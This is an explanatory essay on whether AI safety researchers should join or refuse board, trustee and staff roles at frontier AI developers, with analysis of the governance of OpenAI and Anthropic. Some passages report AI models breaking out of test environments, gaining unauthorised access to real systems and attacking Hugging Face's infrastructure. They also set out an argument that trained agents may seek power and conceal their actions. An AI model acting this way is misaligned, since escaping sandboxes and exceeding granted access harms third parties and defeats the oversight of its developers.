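# Joining or refusing governance roles at frontier AI developers

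## What is the choice between joining and refusing?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems offer board seats, advisory posts and jobs to people who think those systems are dangerous, and those people have to decide whether to accept. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry, saying that neither company was acting responsibly (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A day later Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Both men thought the industry was on an unsafe course, and their different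 choices raise the question of when a role inside it does more for safety than staying out.

### The companies and the danger

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Its managers decide how fast to train the next model, which tests to run before release, how well to guard the model against theft, and when to stop. Safety-minded outsiders face the choice of joining or refusing. Their main aim is to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and they do not yet hold a role at a frontier developer.

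Many of them most fear loss of control, meaning that AI systems would act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody could reverse the result. The first step in Christiano's argument for this fear concerns speed. Once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, every improvement in training yields more and better automated researchers, which find further improvements. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks this loop may be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade or so. OpenAI had predicted that it might reach the necessary capabilities within 18 months, while Christiano guessed that it would take between several months and several years.

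The second step is that AI agents might learn to seek power and resources, and to hide what they have done. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so agents learn whatever earns the reward, and this behaviour goes along with high reward. The argument depends on both steps. Rapid progress would alarm fewer people if developers had a reliable method of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and people can usually switch off a misaligned agent of modest ability.

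Events in the summer of 2026 gave the second step some support. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. One model attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. These incidents are good evidence that models take actions nobody asked for, but weaker evidence for the lasting, concealed ambitions in Christiano's argument.

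Estimates of the danger vary, and they cover different outcomes and time periods. In September, Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and described the figures as subjective beliefs. By November, he said the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of all humans dying within a decade at more than 10%. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

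People who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but he kept working there. Coxon left, Hubinger stayed and Christiano joined, though all three held roughly the same view of the risk. Their choices make sense only if we also consider what each believed one person in a particular post could change.

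### Four kinds of role

Directors and trustees hold formal power. A director votes on a board with legal authority over the company or over the nonprofit that controls it. A trustee may hold that power indirectly. For example, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no Anthropic equity but can appoint a majority of the company's board. The exact terms of a role matter more than its title. Christiano has a seat on the nonprofit's board and on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, but he is only a non-voting observer on the operating company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

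An adviser, usually part-time, gives opinions that managers can ignore. Advisers influence a company through the quality of their advice, their access to senior people, and sometimes the embarrassment their departure would cause.

Employees do the work itself. A few, such as alignment researchers and security engineers, work directly on reducing risk. Most jobs at a frontier developer make its models more capable or its business more successful, whatever the employee thinks. Coxon's job, on the early, large-scale stage of training, was one of these. Employees can argue with managers, organise colleagues and withhold labour, but they have no vote on the company's decisions.

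An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside the company. Assessors see far more than the public does and answer to their own organisation. They generally have no power to stop anything, and their influence depends on what they are allowed to examine and publish.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he described two ways people respond when a firm, party or state they depend on gets worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes supplier, a member resigns or an investor withdraws money. Voice means trying to change the organisation from within by arguing, voting or objecting. Exit hurts managers, but they learn little from it about what went wrong. They learn a good deal from voice, though speaking up takes time, effort and perhaps money. Hirschman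 assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyal, and on that assumption a dissatisfied person will tend to leave.

The difficulty is that the most dissatisfied people can be the first to leave. Lowenstein (2025) retells Hirschman's observation that the Nigerian railways performed badly without provoking much demand for reform. The most disgruntled freight customers had easily switched to private truckers, so the railways no longer heard their complaints and were left with the customers who minded least.

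Managers may be relieved when their company's most persistent internal critic resigns. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman wrote that the rulers of a "lazy monopoly" might want to create some openings for exit for people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". The point also applies to any company that can fill a vacancy quickly, even if, like a frontier developer, it is not a monopoly.

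Hirschman also held that a credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more closely to someone who might leave. The threat is credible only if the person can afford to leave, and it has force only if losing them would hurt the organisation. An irreplaceable alignment researcher with savings and another job offer is therefore in a much stronger position to object than a colleague who needs the salary, even if the colleague has the better argument.

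Loyalty, the third term, is an attachment that makes leaving painful. It keeps critics in place long enough to speak, and it makes their threats to leave more effective, since everyone knows they would rather stay. Beyond some point, loyalty weakens their influence, because managers have little reason to make concessions to someone who will never leave.

Hirschman later came to think that using voice could be a benefit in itself. People who care about a cause may find arguing for it rewarding, and would then stay and object for longer than his original account predicts. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a political science article, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when they can't leave, because people without an exit have reason to act together. It argues that leaders respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. Many employees of frontier developers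 are probably in this middle position. They are free to resign, but part of their pay is stock that becomes theirs only over time. At Anthropic, none of it does in the first six months, Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Hirschman also observed that some organisations produce things that nobody can escape. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people taught in public schools. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a frontier AI developer stops contributing to its models but remains exposed to their effects.

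### Refusal

In Hirschman's account, exit and voice are options for people who are already customers or members of an organization. A person who turns down a seat or a job has no business or membership to withdraw and no internal meeting at which to object, so refusal is neither exit nor voice in Hirschman's sense and needs separate treatment.

Refusing a role, like resigning from one, denies the company a person's labour, judgement and good name, but it usually attracts less attention. When an employee resigns, managers lose someone whose value they know, colleagues notice, and the person can describe what they saw. If a candidate declines, the company approaches the next one, often without anyone else hearing of it. A refusal is therefore likely to change little unless the candidate is hard to replace or explains the decision in public.

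A person who refuses takes on no obligations. They hold no stock whose value depends on the company's success, and they sign no non-disparagement agreement, which would forbid them to criticise the company during or after their employment. They can still speak to legislators, journalists and the company itself, though as an outsider with less information.

A candidate also has bargaining power between receiving an offer and answering it. Threatening to refuse the job works much like threatening to quit later, and a company that badly wants a particular person may agree to terms that it would not grant an existing employee.

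### Leverage

To compare these options one needs a common measure. Leverage is the difference a person's choice makes to a company's or government's safety decisions, compared with what would have happened otherwise:

leverage of joining = safety decisions if the person joins − safety decisions if the person refuses

People tend to neglect what would happen if the candidate refused. That includes the work of whoever would take the post instead and whatever the candidate would achieve elsewhere.

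Suppose that a frontier developer offers a respected researcher a seat on the committee that will decide whether to delay a risky model. If the researcher refuses, the company will appoint its second choice. In this invented example, the chance of a delay is 40% with the researcher, 30% with the second choice, and 10% with the seat empty. The leverage of joining is therefore 10 percentage points, though it would be 30 if the seat would otherwise stay empty. The difference is due to replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work in the role if a given person refused it.

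Now suppose the researcher's name reassures legislators, who drop a plan for compulsory outside tests, and the less famous second choice would not have reassured them. If the plan would have added 4 points to the chance of a delay, the leverage of joining falls to 6. If it would have added 12, leverage is −2, and a delay is less likely than if the researcher had refused, even though the researcher argues well on the committee. This loss is a legitimacy cost, the harm done when a respected person's presence makes a company look safer than it is.

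Neither quantity is easy to estimate. A candidate is rarely fully replaceable, because the company presumably expects more from them than from its second choice. The second choice can also be worse than leaving the seat empty. If that person would oppose every delay and bring the chance down to 5%, the leverage of joining rises from 10 to 35 percentage points, before subtracting any harm from lending the company legitimacy.

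People also use the same reasoning to excuse harmful work, arguing that somebody else would do it anyway. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Companies use the argument too. Coxon says Anthropic's staff keep racing because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. In both cases, the strength of the argument depends on the evidence about what the substitute would do.

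How much undue legitimacy an appointment gives a developer depends on how other people interpret it. The OpenAI Foundation presented Christiano as "an independent voice" on the industry's safeguards. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. A disclaimer like this reduces the undue legitimacy only among people who read and believe it.

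### How each choice could help or harm

Joining could help in several ways:

- A director can vote for a delay, and an employee can build a better test or safeguard.
- Insiders see unreleased models, internal incidents and the reasons behind decisions.
- The person may keep a less careful candidate out of the post.
- Someone who has joined can later threaten to resign, and can resign with first-hand knowledge.

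It could also do harm:

- The person's work may speed up the systems they fear.
- Their reputation may reassure regulators or the public without good reason.
- Pay, friendships and daily company may change their views or their candour. One critic, in a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers, the critic included, to behave with low integrity.
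- The role may close off other work. Christiano, who also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, has to stay out of all its model evaluations.

Refusing a role could help because it withholds scarce skill from the company and leaves the person free to criticise it and to spend time on research, government work or campaigning. Explaining the refusal in public may also warn others about the company. But refusing could also do harm. The post may go to somebody less careful, the person may know too little to criticise the company accurately, and if enough safety-minded people refuse, the company may fill up with staff who see no problem.

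## What can boards and trusts at these companies do?

A board or trust has formal power only if a charter, a contract or an agreement with a government grants it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built an unusual structure to protect a public mission. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can directly hold back a model, while Anthropic's trustees choose most of the directors, who supervise the managers. Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable body, and each belongs to a larger company whose founders control the votes.

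### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit entities are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation ahead of their own interests and those of whoever appointed them. A director chosen by Anthropic's trustees therefore doesn't have to follow the trustees' instructions, and the trustees can only persuade or replace the director. Courts seldom overturn a decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith, so a director who votes for an expensive delay runs little legal risk.

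A director's duty of loyalty includes confidentiality. Directors may speak about the dangers of AI in general, but they usually may not publish what they learn in the boardroom just because they think the public should know it. A director who loses a vote can have the dissent recorded in the minutes, resign, or report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Delaware law also lets directors inspect the corporation's records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and they can go to court if managers refuse. This right covers only the corporation on whose board they sit.

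Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations, a legal form for businesses that pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Directors of an ordinary corporation work for its stockholders' long-run financial benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share listing, its directors must balance that benefit with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

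Public benefit corporation status permits directors to give up profit for safety but does not specify how much. Under the Delaware statute, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic accepts in its account of its trust that public benefit status alone does not make directors accountable to the public.

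OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule than Anthropic's, who can lawfully weigh lost revenue against a safety concern. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out, and that interpretation determines which decisions the rule covers. A decision about how fast to train the next model, for instance, could count as a safety question or as ordinary business.

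### OpenAI: the Foundation and its committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could review the change because state attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the change, judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

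The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, but its control comes from a special class of shares called Class N. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell or merge the business, or create new shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

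A company's own board normally dismisses its chief executive, so the Foundation would have to persuade the company's directors to do it or replace them with people who would. In November 2023, before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within days.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more direct power over models than any other body at these companies. It can require changes "up to and including halting the release of models", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow release. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

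Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for judging whether a model is safe enough, an internal advisory group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates then makes the first decision (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Safety and Security Committee has to step in to change that decision, so its power depends on learning about a problem in time.

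The committee's authority over training runs is less certain. The agreements explicitly let it halt releases, but they mention model development only as something for it to oversee and review. The approval right may extend further, and the committee might argue that pausing a run is a "mitigation measure", but the contract that would settle this is not public. The uncertainty matters because much of the danger that worries safety-minded outsiders arises before release, while a company trains, tests and uses a model internally.

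The agreements favour the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, in access to information. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever the company's directors receive. This lets him see what managers put before the board, but gives him no right to search the company's files. The memorandum guarantees this access only to the chair. Paul Christiano, as an observer on the company's board, lacks the inspection rights of a company director.

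The Foundation's board has another power that could matter more. The company must supply, free of charge, the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. A determined board could use this clause to demand its own testers with access to unreleased models.

The attorneys general oversee these arrangements. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general in advance of any material change to the SSC's authority, and give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its right to appoint directors. This notice is weaker than a veto but allows time for a lawsuit. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, which gives at least some directors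 a proper channel for raising concerns outside the company. A San Francisco court would hear disputes, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

The main weakness is the overlap between the two boards. Until September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the Foundation's directors were largely overseeing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thought the deal was stronger than earlier proposals but said of the shared directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, partly from the company's own chief compliance officer.

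The agreements required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment met Delaware's version of that condition. California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director, which on a strict reading means someone already on the board in 2025.

### Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) acts mainly by electing company directors. It does this through a special class of stock, Class T, which has no economic value. Lawyers who worked on the trust explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the number of directors the trustees could elect would rise in stages. The trust now elects and can remove four of the seven directors.

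Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They own no equity, take no share of the company's profits and are paid only for their time, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. But the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

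There are places for five trustees, and in late October 2026 four people filled them:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and adviser to the US government on defence technology, who joined in October.

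The trust's fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his conduct as a trustee. But the rule against trustees holding equity protects their independence less if they can move straight into an executive post.

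Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none of the four made their career in that field. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic has defended its choices on other grounds, with its president, Daniela Amodei, praising Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That habit is useful in an overseer, but it does not replace technical knowledge of how models fail.

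The trustees' powers beyond choosing directors are harder to establish. They advise the board and management. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who read the company's certificate of incorporation. The writer thought the warning was meant to let trustees act through the directors they choose. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block major decisions outright. Both accounts date from October, before the listing, when Anthropic had not published the trust agreement that would show which is right.

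Even on the more generous account, trustees who wanted to halt a model would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to outvote their colleagues and instruct management. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires release decisions to go to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

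Vacancies weaken the trust further. In early October, one of the four board seats it fills had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break ties. The trust's three directors could not, on their own, stop a release that the other three wanted. They also had too few votes to dismiss the chief executive, although he could not break a tie over his own dismissal.

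### How the trust can be overridden, before and after the listing

Under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers' article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance called this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the company learned how well the trust worked. Critics read the clause as proof that the trust could act only while large investors tolerated it. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) in June still favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's, even though investors could terminate the trust and the tension between mission and money remained.

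When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders received a single Class F share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders received Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Neither class pays its holders anything.

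Public investors can therefore cast at most 49.9% of the votes on a general matter, which makes them less of a threat to the trust than a typical company's stockholders would be. Insiders are a greater threat. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. If so, the managers the trustees are supposed to check, including the chief executive and the president, hold half of the power to override them. Employees could still protect the trustees by voting with them if staff sided with safety in a dispute. But staff also own stock, and a long delay might cost them a great deal.

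Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder, as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. If the Class T stock passes to someone without a duty to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions under the filing. Anthropic describes such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

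The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

A safety-minded outsider who wanted a formal vote over Google DeepMind would need a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent. That board also oversees a search engine, a video platform and a cloud business, which leaves it less time for AI safety. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through special shares, so together they can vote out any director. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation without a public benefit purpose, but its directors can still defend caution as good for the business in the long run.

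xAI is part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is both chief executive and the controlling shareholder. SpaceX's directors could vote to stop a model or even to dismiss Musk, but he has the votes to replace them. xAI's own history also shows how easily a public purpose can disappear when no outside body guards it: the company registered as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status the next year.

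### The powers compared

"Indirectly" in the table means a body can act only by changing who sits on the company's board. The entries on dismissal at the Foundation are based on usual nonprofit practice, because the agreements with the attorneys general do not cover dismissal.

| Body | Stop a release or a training run? | See internal evidence without management's consent? | Remove the chief executive? | Speak publicly? | Who can dismiss members? |
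|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Release: yes, through the SSC. Training: no explicit power | Partly; it decides what staff, research and models it reasonably needs | Indirectly | Yes, except on confidential matters | Other Foundation directors |
| OpenAI's SSC | Release: yes. Training: depends on an unpublished contract | The chair sees what company directors see | No | Yes, except on confidential matters | The Foundation board |
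| Anthropic's LTBT | Indirectly; reports differ on a direct veto over major decisions | Advance notice of some actions; wider access unclear | Indirectly | Terms unclear | Fellow trustees, at yearly elections; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, by majority vote | Yes; directors can inspect records | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, except on confidential matters | The LTBT for four seats; in practice the founders for three |
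| Alphabet's board (Google DeepMind) | Yes, by majority vote | Yes; directors can inspect records | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, except on confidential matters | In practice Page and Brin |
| SpaceX's board (xAI) | On paper | Yes; directors can inspect records | On paper | Yes, except on confidential matters | In practice Musk |

### Have the powers been used?

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values. Some evidence of intervention has since emerged. In May 2026, testifying in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter said that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more data had held up a release on other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

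This sworn testimony, from the person best placed to know, is the best evidence that any of these bodies has changed what a company did. It leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked them to give up very much.

The summer's break-ins were a harder test because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of unreleased models, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented the harm. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about any of this before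 the attack.

Not For Private Gain objects more broadly that the committee consists of part-time board members with no known staff of their own, while the Foundation has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the Foundation sees itself that way, it may not use some of its formal powers.

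OpenAI has responded to some of this. It assigned the SSC to oversee its investigation of the attack, and in August it announced new safeguards, slower training and a revision of the Preparedness Framework. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it argued that the attorneys general had strengthened its governance and that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" would strengthen it further. Earlier, OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence (KPBS, 2025).

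A share listing could also strain OpenAI's arrangement. The company reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and one critic told Fortune they would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement should investors object to the structure. The Foundation could refuse, but most of the directors who would decide also sit on the company's board.

There is no public testimony about Anthropic's trust comparable to Kolter's, and no known case of the trustees forcing a decision on management. Trustees who pick sensible directors may never need to, so the lack of a public clash proves little either way. Anthropic declined to comment for Reuters' report on its structure. The lawyers who worked on the trust described it in 2023 as a "modest experiment".

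## What happened when safety-minded outsiders took board seats?

OpenAI's nonprofit board provides the longest record of how safety-minded outsiders have used formal power at a frontier developer. Holden Karnofsky held a seat from 2017 to 2021. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley helped dismiss the chief executive in November 2023 and lost their seats within days. Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026, after two attorneys general had rewritten the governance rules.

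### Open Philanthropy's grant and Karnofsky's seat

Open Philanthropy (2017), a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, the funder's executive director, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The funder considered the money secondary, writing that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

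Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few companies at the front of AI research would shape how the technology turned out, and that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description. It expected close involvement with one of them to lead to more safety research, make that research more respectable, and teach it how the field worked. It also thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It accepted that the chance of a large effect was fairly small, but thought it worth the price.

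Karnofsky got a voting seat on the board of OpenAI, which was then a pure nonprofit. He and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which presumably gave him better information than most new directors have and made him a less detached judge of the people he oversaw.

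OpenAI changed a great deal during Karnofsky's four years on its board. In 2018 it published a Charter that promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Karnofsky left in 2021, the year the Amodeis and several colleagues founded Anthropic. There is no public evidence that he was responsible for either the Charter's promise or the for-profit arm.

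Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It appears never to have published a full answer. A former director of Vicarious, another AI company, later read the correspondence from the time, talked to Karnofsky about it, and wrote that it is "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence". The former Vicarious director said only that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Boards reach many decisions by discussion, so the result of a vote doesn't show whether a director changed a colleague's mind beforehand.

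Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents, and that it cared more about the dangers than the company that would probably have taken its place. The second claim is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company, which is even harder to check than the same argument about one person.

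The grant's financial effect is a little easier to estimate. The former Vicarious director thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More likely, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its other donors would have given more. But frontier research is risky, and an extra $30 million pays for more attempts at a result impressive enough to attract an investor like Microsoft.

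Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that Open Philanthropy was really giving its approval in exchange for the seat. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so the grant came to only 3% of its expected funds. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the public support of the leading funder of AI safety work. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Someone deciding a year later where to donate or work would see OpenAI on the funder's list and take that as an endorsement.

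Readers replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that the billion dollars pledged to it was not money it already had. They were right about the pledges. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, which would make Open Philanthropy's share roughly a fifth. That weakens Hoffman's inference that OpenAI must have wanted something other than cash. But it doesn't justify the grant, because Hoffman had also argued that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was paying to enlarge an organisation that in his view made the danger worse.

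The funder's approval of OpenAI may have had its largest effect through recruitment. In a 2023 online debate about the grant, one participant guessed that safety-minded people working at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, a far larger effect than $30 million could buy, but added that most of them did not work there because of the grant. These are guesses, but they suggest that a funder considering a board seat should worry less about the effect of its money than about who will follow it into the company.

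### The dismissal of Sam Altman

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined OpenAI's board in 2018. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined in 2021. Three other directors left during 2023. The remaining members were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They could not agree on whom to add.

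A majority of these six directors could dismiss the chief executive, and all six owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. But they lacked reliable information. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, found that an early version would help plan a terrorist attack without objecting, and that a supposedly safer version was almost the same. He took his concerns to a director and urged the board to try the model themselves.

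Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in *Musk v. OpenAI* in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he conceded that he had known some of it only secondhand.

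The directors wanted a chief executive whose word they could trust, and were not trying to stop a particular model. The timing had to do with the balance of votes. That autumn Toner had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman tried to get her off the board. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that without Toner, the three founders would have outnumbered D'Angelo and McCauley and could have filled the empty seats with directors who agreed with Altman. That would have given Altman a lasting majority on the only body that oversaw him. Gwern was reasoning from outside the company, and the plan depended on Sutskever's vote, which Altman turned out not to have.

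The dispute took five days:

- On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigned the same day, as he recalls in The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026).
- On Sunday 19 November talks about Altman's return broke down, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
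- On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

### Why a legal majority lost

The four directors lost because most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and not because anyone showed that the directors had exceeded their authority. Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible, since nearly all of them could keep their colleagues and their work, and probably their pay. Employees also had money at stake in Altman's return, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and few buyers would have paid that for a company in collapse.

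Microsoft's offer also weakened the safety argument for holding firm. The company had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. If the directors had refused to yield, largely the same people would have built similar models inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone. A director who cared only about reducing risk could reasonably have decided that yielding was the less bad option.

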